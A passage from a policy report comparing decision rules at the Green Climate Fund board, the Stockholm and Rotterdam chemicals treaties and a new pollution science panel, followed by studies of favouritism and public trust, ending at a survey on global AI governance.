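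Feist points out that the 2014 meeting in Barbados also had a divisive agenda and a missing co-chair but did not collapse to the same extent. Governments were then determined to have the fund working before the 2015 Paris climate summit. By 2018 that deadline had passed, and the American member insisted on closing that year's meeting on time even though the board had agreed on nothing. As at the IPCC, requiring consensus favoured members who were content with no decision.

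Three months later, in Bahrain, the board approved more than $1 billion of projects and began the process of raising new money (Devex's *In Bahrain, UN Green Climate Fund board meeting shows a house back in order*). It still had equal seats and no voting procedure. Equal seats and consensus had made the earlier collapse possible, but the collapse also required a dispute over money, an absent co-chair and at least one government that did not mind failure.

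### Who wanted a vote

Developing countries disagreed over whether to adopt a voting procedure. Some of those most exposed to climate change sided with donor governments in wanting one, because they needed the money to flow faster. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran held out longest against it. Ayman Shasly, the Saudi member, warned other developing countries that voting would put them in "an inferior position", because their governments would tell their representatives how to vote (Climate Finance Advisory's *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019)).

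The Green Climate Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019) records the debate in Songdo that July without naming most speakers. Supporters of voting argued that members who could be outvoted would have to explain their objections, whereas under consensus nobody had to give reasons. They expected voting to produce more agreement.

The best argument for keeping the veto was that it let developing-country members stop a decision they had not had time to study. These members had fewer staff to read the large volume of documents, one of them said, and often discovered a serious problem only at the meeting. Another member noted that members can dissociate themselves from a project they dislike but have to live with a policy whether or not they supported it.

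Bose (2019) reports individual members' positions in *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting*, written for the Third World Network. China, which had lost its Shandong project to a veto, preferred a low threshold. Brazil did not consider voting the fund's main problem but agreed that one member should not be able to veto decisions. The United States, which had used its veto nine months earlier, asked for a three-quarters threshold. Egypt wanted any three members from one side to be able to block a policy. The table shows how many opponents would have been needed to block a decision under each proposal if all 24 members voted.

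| Proposal | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|
| Co-chairs: two-thirds of the board and two-thirds of each side | 5 from one side |
| United States: three-quarters of the board | 7 from anywhere |
| Unnamed member: 19 votes | 6 from anywhere |
| Egypt: a veto for any three members from one side | 3 from one side |
| Rule adopted | 5 from anywhere, or 4 from one side |

Eight members worked out the final rule overnight, and the board adopted it at 3 am on 9 July 2019. The eight came from Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay, Armenia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. None represented the small island states or the least developed countries. Each of those groups had only one seat, so the number of votes needed to block a decision was especially important to them.

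Donors had influence beyond their seats because they could attach conditions to their contributions. People involved told the Third World Network that developed countries had made the voting procedure "a condition" of new contributions (Bose (2019), in *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making in the absence of consensus*). The board finally adopted the procedure by consensus, which one member said showed that it didn't need a voting procedure.

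### Four opponents out of twelve

A decision passes if at least four-fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless four or more members from developed countries or four or more from developing countries vote against it. When all 24 members vote, a decision needs 20 votes, so any five opponents can block it. Four can block it only if they are all from developed countries or all from developing countries.

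The blocking numbers are the same as in the ozone fund, but they represent very different shares of the membership.

| | Ozone fund | Green Climate Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 (7 on each side) | 24 (12 on each side) |
| Votes needed | 10 | 20 |
| Opponents who can block from anywhere | 5 (36% of members) | 5 (21% of members) |
| Opponents who can block from one side | 4 of 7 (57% of the side) | 4 of 12 (33% of the side) |

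A new policy would fail at the GCF even if all twelve developed countries and eight of the twelve developing countries on its board supported it. If the GCF had copied the ozone fund's proportions, a decision would need 16 votes, including seven from each side, and six opponents on one side could block it. Both rules prevent one side from overriding most of the other, but the GCF's rule also lets a minority on either side block what the rest of that side wants.

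The rule protects only fairly large minorities. Each of the three regional groups has three seats and needs one ally to block a decision. The African members, for example, could do so with the help of the member for the least developed countries. The members for the least developed countries and the small island states have only two votes between them. Jeremiah Sokan of Liberia, who represented the least developed countries, told the board that the rule put them in a very difficult position. His one seat represented 47 countries, and he would need three allies among developing countries to block something he could previously have stopped alone. But the rule also meant that no single government could stop a project in one of those countries.

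Absences also affect how easily members can block a decision. If only 19 members vote, 16 must be in favour, so any four opponents can block, whichever countries they represent. But the four-member rule doesn't adjust when one side has empty seats. With two seats empty, developing countries would have to find their four opponents among ten members. One member complained that the board often took decisions on the last afternoon of a meeting, when colleagues from developing countries had already left to catch flights. The Latin American and Caribbean seats rotate every year, and several were vacant for much of 2020 to 2023.

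Members can also still veto some decisions, because the board needs consensus to exclude particular developing countries from any of the fund's financial instruments or terms, to let donors restrict their contributions to certain regions or sectors, or to change the voting procedure. Developing countries pressed hardest for the first two exceptions to voting because they feared donors would use votes to limit who could receive grants.

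A member cannot call a vote alone. The co-chairs must jointly decide that the board has exhausted its efforts to reach consensus, so either can presumably block a vote by disagreeing. If a member objects to the co-chairs' decision, four-fifths of those voting must confirm it. In 2022 the board extended the voting rule to appointments. If a member still rejects the winner of a confidential ballot after further talks and will not stand aside, the board votes on the appointment under the four-fifths rule (Green Climate Fund's *Next steps in the event that a Board member is unable to join consensus*).

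### The Shandong vote

Kalinowski, who attended board meetings as an observer, reports that the board first held a formal vote in November 2019, on the same Shandong project that the United States had blocked a year earlier. The United States and Japan objected, but the project passed by 19 votes to two, with one abstention. Kalinowski gives the threshold as two-thirds, which was the figure in the co-chairs' draft, but 19 of 21 votes is also well above four-fifths.

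Developing countries have only twelve votes, so at least seven developed countries must have voted for the project against the wishes of two of the fund's largest donors. This weakens the idea that a board with equal seats will always split into two blocs. It is also the best available evidence of how the consensus rule had affected decisions. The division of seats was the same at both meetings and the United States objected at both, but once the board could vote, two objectors could not block the project.

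Members can also register dissent without forcing a vote. At the 40th board meeting, France recorded an abstention but let a project pass by consensus, according to GCF Watch's *Day 3 of the 40th GCF Board Meeting*. As with the ozone committee's unbroken consensus, it is hard to tell whether the possibility of a vote affected the outcome.

### Slow policies after 2019

The board was still slow under the new rule. Hopkins and Rastogi counted 91 decisions in 2020 and 2021, of which only ten dealt with strategy or policy. The board took 38 of the 91 decisions between meetings, including seven of the ten on strategy or policy. For decisions between meetings, the secretariat circulates a draft and members have a fixed period to object. The 2019 voting procedure generally does not cover these decisions, which made up more than two-fifths of the total.

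The pandemic makes the period hard to interpret. Five of the six meetings took place online, across time zones that kept some members up until the early morning, and contested text is difficult to negotiate by video. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's 2022 *SPR Synthesis Topical Brief* reported that the procedures for voting and for making decisions between meetings were improving efficiency, but it gave no measurements. Policy work did speed up in 2022, but members also began meeting in person again that year.

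The final review by the GCF's Independent Evaluation Unit, published in 2023, found that the board was good at routine work. By late 2022 it had approved $11.4 billion for projects. Policies took much longer. Guidance on adaptation took 61 months from the board's first request to approval, and a revised framework for accrediting the organisations that run projects took 54. A policy on when to offer grants or cheap loans had been pending for at least five years. About 70% of survey respondents thought the board was ineffective at approving policies, and 96% wanted more timely decisions. Only 50 people responded, about 30% of those invited, and they included staff and observers as well as board members.

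The review concludes that parity "brings legitimacy but compromises efficiency". The evidence for legitimacy is that board members said in interviews that parity brings it, and that members and observers thought developing countries had more influence at the Green Climate Fund than at the Global Environment Facility, an older fund linked to the World Bank. However, about 40% of survey respondents did not think the board's structure represented the whole membership.

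The evidence on efficiency fits several explanations, including disagreement among members about what the fund was for. Some wanted it to work like a development bank and attract private investment, while others wanted it to pay for whatever developing countries requested. With equal seats and a high voting threshold, neither camp could impose its view, and the fund's strategic plan for 2020–2023 tried to include everything. A board controlled by donors would probably have chosen sooner, on the donors' terms. To that extent, equal seats slow decisions, and a vote that needs support from both sides cannot change that.

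But much of the delay would have happened under almost any division of seats. The board has to approve nearly every policy, including some that other organisations leave to staff. Most members spend less than half their time on the fund, and about 60% have no more than one full-time assistant. More than half of the survey respondents said policies always or often stalled in committees. The two sides also have different professional backgrounds. The evaluators found that 80–90% of developed-country members came from finance or foreign ministries, while many developing-country members were climate negotiators, who bring habits and grievances from the UN talks.

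Developing countries hold 16 of the 32 seats on the Global Environment Facility's council. Kalinowski describes the council's decisions as strictly consensual, although the evaluation unit also lists voting among its methods. Members report a high level of trust and a common purpose, so a council can work with near-parity and consensus. The facility's council may be calmer than the Green Climate Fund's board partly because developing countries have less influence on it, which would leave donors with less to fight about.

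Board delays are only part of the reason money reaches countries slowly. In its first four years, the GCF paid out 10% of the funding it had approved, compared with 26% at the Global Environment Facility and 42% at the Adaptation Fund, another UN climate fund. Joe Thwaites of the World Resources Institute, who compiled the figures, attributed part of the problem to partner organisations. The World Bank, for example, took three and a half years after its accreditation to sign project agreements.

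Equal seats have also not given organisations in developing countries an equal role in running projects. Kalinowski found that international bodies ran 86% of the fund's projects in 2020, and local ones 14%. He attributes this partly to application and reporting requirements that small organisations struggle to meet.

### The replenishment dispute of 2026

In July 2026, at a meeting in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, the board launched its third round of fundraising, for 2028 to 2031, after another argument over who should pay. According to *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026), written for the Third World Network, developed countries wanted more contributors, including private investors and philanthropists. France complained that two-thirds of the money came from just five countries. Developing countries replied that the climate convention obliges developed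 countries to pay, and that the board should settle only the procedure for now. The United Kingdom had already told the fund that it would halve its existing pledge.

The split among developing countries over voting did not reappear when members argued about new sources of money. Germany's member told the small island states and the least developed countries that rejecting these sources would "make your countries poorer". Pakistan accused Germany of trying to divide and rule, and the members for both groups sided with the other developing countries.

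A small group from both sides negotiated a compromise, and Chatterjee mentions no vote. The compromise dropped the disputed annex on contributions and left the board to settle that policy by its first meeting of 2027. A vote would not have helped the donors, because they have at most twelve votes and four developing countries could have defeated their text. Developing countries could not have used a vote to obtain more money either, as was also true of the ozone fund. The disputes of 2014, 2018 and 2026 all concerned the terms on which donors would pay, and they arose both before and after the board gained the ability to vote.

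The 2026 dispute spread less than the one in 2018, when a quarrel over fundraising helped to block every project on the agenda. In 2026 the board put off a policy on fees but approved ten projects worth $369.1 million, including its first in Syria. The voting rule may be part of the reason, since a member who wanted to hold up a project would now have needed at least three allies. But the United States, which had been willing to leave the 2018 meeting with nothing decided, was apparently no longer taking part.

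## The chemicals treaties: expert committees under voting and under consensus

Two treaties on hazardous chemicals allow a different comparison from the Green Climate Fund, whose board changed its voting rule after it began operating. Both treaties have operated since 2004 with nearly identical expert committees, but governments decide on the committees' advice by a different rule under each treaty.

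The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, which last for years, build up in animals and people, and travel far from where they are used. When governments add a chemical to its lists, they agree to end or restrict production and use. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade. Each country states whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision, but listing does not ban the chemical.

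### Two committees of 31

Each treaty has a committee of 31 government-designated experts that reviews candidate chemicals and recommends which to list. Both treaties divide the seats among regions in the same way.

| UN regional group | Seats | Share of seats | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 26% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 8 | 26% | 28% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 10% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 16% | 17% |
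| Western Europe and Others | 7 | 23% | 15% |

These shares roughly follow the number of countries in each region, with a few extra seats for the Western group, whereas IPBES gives every region the same number of seats.

The committees must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote. If all 31 members vote, a recommendation needs 21 votes. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean together have exactly 21 seats. The other two regional groups have ten, one fewer than they need to block a recommendation.

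The difference is in how the plenaries, where all the parties meet, make decisions. Stockholm's parties can amend the treaty by a three-quarters vote as a last resort, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page, and the treaty applies the same procedure to new chemicals. If 160 parties voted, it would take 41 opponents to block a listing. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the parties can add a chemical only by consensus, so one opponent can block a listing.

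The parties to the Stockholm Convention never agreed on a general rule for voting on matters of substance, according to a factsheet from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency. They can therefore use the three-quarters vote only where the treaty itself provides for it. *Framework for the Future* (Kemp 2014), a study of voting in the UN climate talks, found that disputes over voting had left both chemicals treaties, the biodiversity convention and the climate convention with provisional rules.

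### Endosulfan

Endosulfan is an insecticide that farmers used on cotton, tea, cashews and many other crops. The European Union proposed listing it under the Stockholm Convention in 2007. India, the largest producer, opposed the proposal.

The committee first checks whether a chemical meets the treaty's screening criteria, then writes a risk profile, and finally considers what controls would cost and what farmers or manufacturers could use instead. India's expert disputed the evidence on endosulfan and objected to settling a scientific question by vote. The committee voted anyway, more than once, and in October 2010 it recommended a global phase-out with some exemptions.

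The conference accepted the recommendation in April 2011 without a vote. Governments gave India much of what it wanted, including a promise of help finding alternatives and temporary exemptions for named combinations of crops and pests. If India had held out, the other parties could have outvoted it and offered less.

India had reason to settle apart from the threat of a vote, because a new listing would not automatically bind it. The Stockholm Convention lets a party reject an addition, or declare on joining that additions will bind it only once it ratifies them individually. India and Canada both made such a declaration. According to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022), the 2011 decision on endosulfan did not enter into force for Canada until 1 August 2022, more than eleven years after the conference adopted it.

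India's Supreme Court suspended the production and sale of endosulfan in May 2011, before the treaty required India to act. The case concerned illness in Kerala villages where aircraft had sprayed cashew plantations. The Stockholm decision may have made the order easier to give, but the domestic campaign had begun long before it.

Endosulfan is the closest thing to a controlled test of the two rules because it came before both the Stockholm and Rotterdam conferences. The Rotterdam conference, which could not vote, failed to list it in 2008 because India objected. It listed endosulfan by consensus in June 2011, two months after the decision by the Stockholm conference, which could vote. By then India had little left to protect.

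### Chrysotile

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only form of asbestos still in wide commercial use, mostly in cement roofing and pipes. It causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The Rotterdam list already includes the other five forms.

The experts had already recommended listing chrysotile when the conference first considered it in 2006, but by 2025 ten conferences had failed to agree. The objectors changed over time. In 2011 India withdrew its opposition, but Canada, which still mined asbestos, refused to join a consensus. Canada announced in 2012 that it would no longer object, but at the next conference Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe and others kept chrysotile off the list. A consensus rule requires every objector to give way at the same meeting. With more than 150 parties, that may never happen, even if each could be persuaded at some point.

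A Rotterdam Convention (2023) brochure on a proposed reform explains that the conference has failed to list some chemicals even after confirming that they meet the treaty's criteria. The governments that refuse these listings accept that the criteria are met, so the dispute is not mainly about the committee's work. Exporters fear, probably rightly, that buyers will treat a listing as a warning label and look for other products.

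Consensus therefore did little direct damage to the assessment. The experts' findings remain public, and an importing country can act on them without waiting for the conference. But the countries that most need the treaty lack the staff to follow scientific reviews or inspect cargo. Unless chrysotile is listed, nobody has to ask for their consent before shipping it to them.

The reform would create a separate annex, Annex VIII, for chemicals that meet the criteria but cannot get consensus. The parties could add chemicals to it by a three-quarters vote, and exporters would need the importing country's explicit consent to ship them. The conference did not adopt the proposal in 2023. The parties sometimes vote when the treaty allows it. In 2019, after some 15 years of failed talks, they voted 120 to six to adopt a procedure for dealing with non-compliance.

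### What the two records can support

| | Stockholm | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a listing | Parties end or restrict production and use | Exporters respect importers' decisions |
| If the committee lacks consensus | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote |
| If the plenary lacks consensus on a listing | Three-quarters vote | No listing |
| Can a party stay outside a new listing? | Yes | No |
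| Listed in 2025 | Chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | Carbosulfan and some formulations of fenthion |

By 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention had added 25 chemicals or groups of chemicals to the original twelve. They had accepted every chemical their committee recommended for listing, though often with exemptions. Rotterdam's parties have accepted a clearly smaller share of their committee's recommendations. The exact figure depends on whether repeated failures to list the same chemical are counted separately, as with chrysotile, which the parties failed to list at ten conferences.

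Rotterdam's parties still list some chemicals by consensus. In 2023 they agreed to list terbufos, a highly toxic insecticide, in a decision reprinted in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2024). The committee's agenda for September 2026 covered eight candidates, seven of them pesticides, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026). Listing any that it recommends will require the agreement of every party present.

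A Stockholm listing requires much more of governments than a Rotterdam listing, so it should attract more resistance. Stockholm nevertheless has the better record, which strengthens the case for voting.

Other differences between the two conventions weaken the comparison. Many of the chemicals on Stockholm's lists were already obsolete or in decline when governments added them, while Rotterdam covers products that companies still export. Stockholm also allows exemptions, which a reluctant government can bargain for. Rotterdam has no equivalent, because a chemical is either listed or not.

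A party's right to opt out of a decision may matter as much as the voting rule. The Stockholm Convention allows voting and lets parties opt out of the result. Under the Rotterdam Convention, adding a chemical to the main list requires consensus and binds every party, although parties can opt out of changes to other annexes. Both combinations make sense because a government will tolerate being outvoted more readily if the result does not bind it. The comparison therefore cannot show what would happen if a body adopted Stockholm's voting rule without its opt-out.

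### Consensus or a last-resort vote

The usual argument for consensus is that it improves compliance. International bodies have few means of forcing governments to act, so a government that loses a vote may ignore the result. Some of the 13 people Kemp interviewed about the climate talks raised this concern. Kemp replies that a body can attach benefits to compliance, such as access to carbon markets or climate finance. He adds that losing a few reluctant members can be worthwhile if the rest adopt something stronger. This second argument suits some problems better than others. Twenty countries that phase out a pesticide protect their own farm workers whatever other countries do. But if the leading producer of a chemical that drifts around the world leaves the treaty, the remaining members may achieve very little.

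Kemp thinks an objector bargains more readily when others can outvote it, contrary to the argument that a body which must satisfy everyone will look harder for a solution. He cites a survey of international institutions by Hovi and Sprinz, which found that 79% practised consensus although only 47% had it in their written rules. Many bodies that are free to vote evidently prefer not to. As with the ozone committee's unbroken consensus, that could reflect the threat of a vote or just diplomatic habit. The endosulfan decision is better evidence, though only one case, because the same objector faced both rules over the same chemical.

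A veto gives the smallest island state the same formal power as China, but in practice small states are badly placed to use it. Kemp describes how the chairs of the 2010 climate summit declared agreement over Bolivia's protests. Two years later, the chair of another summit ignored Russia's objections, and in 2013 Russia responded by blocking the agenda of one of the convention's permanent bodies for two weeks. Bolivia had the same formal veto but much less power to retaliate when it was ignored. A vote with a high threshold gives small states no individual veto, but they are numerous, and 41 of them voting together could block a Stockholm listing.

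Kemp would prefer a compromise that requires larger majorities for more sensitive decisions, with the highest thresholds for decisions about money and substance. He judges decision rules by whether they help to limit climate change and deliberately sets aside whether they are fair. Someone who gives more weight to procedure could accept most of his evidence and still want consensus.

India's expert raised a further objection over endosulfan, that scientific bodies should not vote on facts. But the Stockholm committee's votes lead to a recommendation, and someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to make one. Giving each expert a veto would also be a way of deciding, and it would favour leaving the chemical in use.

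### The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution

In June 2025, governments meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. It is meant to do for pollution what the IPCC and IPBES do for climate and biodiversity. Negotiators argued over voting until nearly the end of the talks.

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), supporters of a last-resort vote said it could break a stalemate and stop governments from using consensus as a veto. Many delegates rejected voting on substance, and one said that voting on science would undermine the panel's legitimacy. After a night of informal talks, governments agreed to decide matters of substance by consensus "unless otherwise provided for by the rules of procedure". Procedural matters could go to a vote, but changing the rules would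 require consensus.

Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had reminded delegates that the panel would impose no obligations. The compliance argument for consensus is therefore much weaker here than in a treaty. The argument against voting on science is stronger, but it applies to only part of the plenary's work. Governments also elect officers, pass budgets and choose an office, and a majority vote on any of these would not affect a scientific finding.

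The panel broadly followed IPBES in allocating seats. An Interdisciplinary Expert Committee will help define the panel's reports and choose the people who write them. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), an article by two chemists who attended the talks for the Royal Society of Chemistry, reports that governments will nominate the members and the plenary will elect them, with equal numbers from each UN region. Governments left that number open. The two chemists doubt that even 30 or 40 people could cover fields from toxicology and waste engineering to anthropology, and propose a register of outside specialists the committee could call on. They also recommend two co-chairs, one each from the global North and South.

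Non-governmental organisations may observe the committee but cannot vote or block consensus. Governments have not decided whether a member state may object to an organisation's presence.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for this panel than for the IPCC, because manufacturers hold much of the data on whether their products are toxic. Before the panel existed, *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (Schäffer, Groh and colleagues, 2023) urged governments to protect it from such conflicts. *Creation of a science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution* (Chabason, 2025) reports that oil and petrochemical companies are sending more representatives to environmental negotiations. The founding meeting forwarded a draft conflict-of-interest policy with its disputed passages still in square brackets.

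*Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026), by IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic pollution, identifies several of those passages. One leaves open whether experts must declare interests from the past four years or only current ones. A toxicologist who left a pesticide company two years ago would have to disclose the job only under the four-year rule. Another passage would limit disclosure to interests that are "significant and relevant", which IPEN opposes because experts would then decide for themselves which of their interests qualify.

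IPEN also wants to remove or sharply cut a procedure for protecting commercially sensitive information, noting that neither the IPCC nor IPBES has one. Secret evidence would make the panel's conclusions harder to check. But some companies may refuse to share unpublished data without protection, and the panel would have to do without it. If the procedure stays, IPEN wants a statement that information on health and environmental safety can never be confidential, which seems a reasonable limit.

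### A first meeting without rules

The panel's first plenary, in Geneva in February 2026, drew more than 700 participants and ended without adopting an agenda. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) lists rules of procedure, a trust fund, a location for the secretariat and a date for the next session among the things the panel still lacked. Governments elected a chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and eight of the ten bureau members.

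The two empty seats belonged to Eastern Europe. Czechia, Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Russia all wanted them, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026). Rules borrowed from the UN Environment Assembly would have let the whole plenary vote on the contested seats. Russia was determined to avoid a vote that its candidate could lose, so it insisted that governments finish the panel's own rules first. A few months earlier, the Eastern European group had also failed to agree on a candidate for the ozone treaty's Implementation Committee. Reserving seats for a region works only if someone else can fill them when the region cannot agree. The plenary does this at IPBES, but governments in the new panel could not agree on whether theirs should.

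Colombia proposed using the Assembly's rules for this one session, and putting the proposal to a vote if anyone objected. Many governments supported it. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed it, with support from Russia, Brazil, Argentina, Mauritius and others. In its account, the EU blames "a small group of countries" for the lack of progress. This understates the opposition, though Saudi Arabia may not have expressed the views of all 54 countries in its group. Some opponents may have wanted the panel to operate independently, as they said.

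The founding compromise allowed votes on procedure, but governments had not yet adopted the rules that contained it, and they disagreed about whether they could adopt those rules by such a vote. Even a one-paragraph decision to set up the trust fund failed, because Russia, Saudi Arabia and India would not accept the Assembly's rules for that purpose.

The choice of headquarters shows the limits of consensus. Kenya offered Nairobi and Switzerland offered Geneva. Negotiators can usually reword a disputed sentence until everyone accepts it, but they cannot settle a choice between two cities that way. One government suggested a simple majority vote, and others refused.

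The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 12 of the 50 rules as agreed, while the Council of the European Union reported provisional agreement on 21 of 52. Either way, governments had barely discussed the expert committee.

Álvarez Pérez then convened an informal meeting on the rules in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026, with 145 participants from 90 member countries and the EU. The secretariat published the resulting papers on 11 November and scheduled an online briefing for 14 December (Geneva Environment Network, *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*, 2026). In early December the resumed session had still not taken place. The panel also had no work programme (Geneva Environment Network, *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals*, 2026) and no expert committee to propose one. At the Geneva meeting, one observer had thought a first assessment in 2030 would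 be "very ambitiously" early.

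## Studies of favouritism, trust and group judgement

Some researchers have come closer to isolating the effects of representation than comparisons between treaties can. They have analysed hundreds of decisions by one board to investigate whether members favour their own countries, shown randomly chosen people different descriptions of an international body to investigate whether representation increases trust in it, and compared groups working on the same task to investigate whether mixed groups judge better.

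### Favouritism on a carbon-credit board

The Clean Development Mechanism let industrialised countries meet part of their targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. A wind farm in India, for example, could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided and sell the credits to a German power company. The cuts had to be "additional", meaning they would not have happened without the mechanism. Otherwise the German company could emit more with no real saving in India to offset it. Investors had good reason to exaggerate additionality. *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects* (Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2009) gives the example of a €100 million wind farm that could earn €6 million a year from credits.

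The Clean Development Mechanism's Executive Board, which decided which projects qualified, had ten members, each with an alternate. The UNFCCC's *First Report of the Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (2001–2002)* (2002) sets out the board's rules. Each UN regional group had one seat, small island states had one, and industrialised and developing countries had two more each. This normally gave developing countries six seats and industrialised countries four.

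If consensus failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast. With ten members voting, that meant eight votes, so any three members could block a decision. The six developing-country members needed at least two votes from the other four, although the rule did not explicitly require a majority on each side. The board voted only twice in its first seven years.

Board members served in a personal capacity, took an oath and could hold no financial interest in any project. *Making an Administrative Trustee Agent* (2009) compares the board to an independent regulatory agency. But members with no money at stake could still care about companies in their home countries, and the rules did little to address this.

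Flues and colleagues examined 985 projects and 239 methodologies that the board had decided on by the end of October 2007. A methodology is a procedure for calculating how much a type of project reduces emissions and testing whether the reduction is additional. They used regression to estimate how much each factor changed the chance of approval when the other measured factors stayed the same. They measured a methodology's quality by the first recommendation from the board's technical panel. Technical assessments of projects were confidential, so one of the three researchers, who was on the assessment team, graded every project himself.

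| Decision | Factor | Estimated change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology (45% approved) | Host country has a national on the board | +22.6 percentage points |
| Methodology (45% approved) | An international organisation, usually the World Bank, developed it | +32.8 percentage points |
| Project (94% approved) | Country buying the credits has a national on the board | +5.4 percentage points, or +0.9 with further controls |

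The largest effect was for organisations that had no seat. The World Bank had expertise, contacts and a presence in most of the debates, which evidently helped at least as much as having a national on the board. The estimates for seats also include alternates, who could speak but not vote. Since the board almost always worked by consensus, any advantage from a seat probably came from being present at meetings rather than from voting.

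Technical quality still mattered most. The board followed the panel's final recommendation on methodologies in 215 of 218 cases, and board membership had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for that recommendation. However, the researchers suspect that lobbying had already influenced the recommendation. A board member chaired the panel, and political and economic factors helped predict the panel's final recommendation but not its first. If they are right, a body can follow its experts' advice and still show favouritism when governments have pressured those experts.

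Another explanation is that countries with good engineers won both seats and approvals. The researchers checked the years before and after each country served and found no significant advantage in either period. That makes favouritism more likely, though a country may also learn what the board wants while its national is serving.

The main weakness is that the countries hosting projects and those buying the credits tended to be on the board at the same time. For methodologies, the effect of the host country's seat was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included both countries' seats. For projects, the effect of the buyer's seat remained significant but was small. The board's approval of all 29 projects from which the World Bank bought credits is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with an approval rate of 94%, that would happen by chance about one time in six.

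The sample also covers only the early years, when the board was less strict. The board eventually registered 7,830 projects, according to the draft decision in the UNFCCC's *Matters relating to the clean development mechanism* (2025), which set 2026 deadlines for closing the scheme.

Studies of other bodies have found larger effects. Flues and colleagues cite research by Kaja and Werker (2009), which found that a seat on the World Bank's board roughly doubled a country's funding from the bank's main lending arm. A seat quota can share this advantage among regions, but countries without a seat still lose out. Rules on members' conduct address the problem more directly. The ozone fund, for instance, does not let countries speak about their own projects. Publishing the technical advice before the board meets would also make favouritism easier to spot.

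### Equal say and public confidence

Public trust is easier to study by experiment, because researchers can invent a rule and randomly choose who reads about it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a short positive statement about an international organisation, such as that it held its meetings in public, while a control group read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The experiment covered the UN's work on conflict and on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

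| What the statement described | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Openness | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

Equal say, the quality closest to a representation rule, had the smallest effect. It was statistically significant when the researchers combined all three exercises, but not in any one of them. For climate change, none of the six statements had a significant effect.

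A quarter of a point is not trivial, since confidence in the UN Security Council and the IMF differed by only about half a point in the control group. The experiment may also understate the effect of years of hearing about a fair process. However, the control group read nothing, so part of each rise may come from reading anything positive about an organisation. "Equal say" is also vague, and respondents might have pictured either one vote per country or votes in proportion to population.

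Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, described a global climate conference to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. They varied whether the conference decided by consensus or majority vote, and whether national legislatures had to approve the results. Respondents then said whether the conference served an important role and should go on making decisions.

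Neither change significantly affected the answers, but the results were imprecise. For the comparison of consensus and legislative approval with majority voting and automatic implementation, the 95% confidence interval was 18 percentage points wide in each country. It included both zero and differences of 13 points in the United States and 15 in Germany. An effect large enough to matter to politicians could therefore have gone undetected.

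Most respondents understood what they had read, and Americans recognised that majority voting would give their country less control. Giving the conference more authority increased its perceived legitimacy among people more interested in international politics. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, did find that an organisation's authority affected legitimacy in the same two countries, so the question is not settled.

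Averages can also hide a conflict between countries that gain from a rule and those that lose. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reports a survey on ways of reforming the UN. The survey covered Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to a summary for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a more democratic UN. Respondents broadly supported representing citizens more directly, but their preferences depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. A quota that raises trust in Argentina could therefore lower it in the United States.

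There is less evidence on elites, even though ministers and senior officials decide whether a country takes part. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) uses a 2017–2019 survey of 860 people in leading positions. Those who thought an international organisation was democratic, effective and fair also tended to see it as legitimate. But this was not an experiment, and people who already like an organisation may describe its procedures more generously.

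### Public opinion on AI bodies

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv come closest to testing membership rules for AI in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. In mid-2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of proposed AI agreements with randomly varied features and chose one from each pair. The number of participating countries ranged from 40 to 160, and the proposal came from the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.

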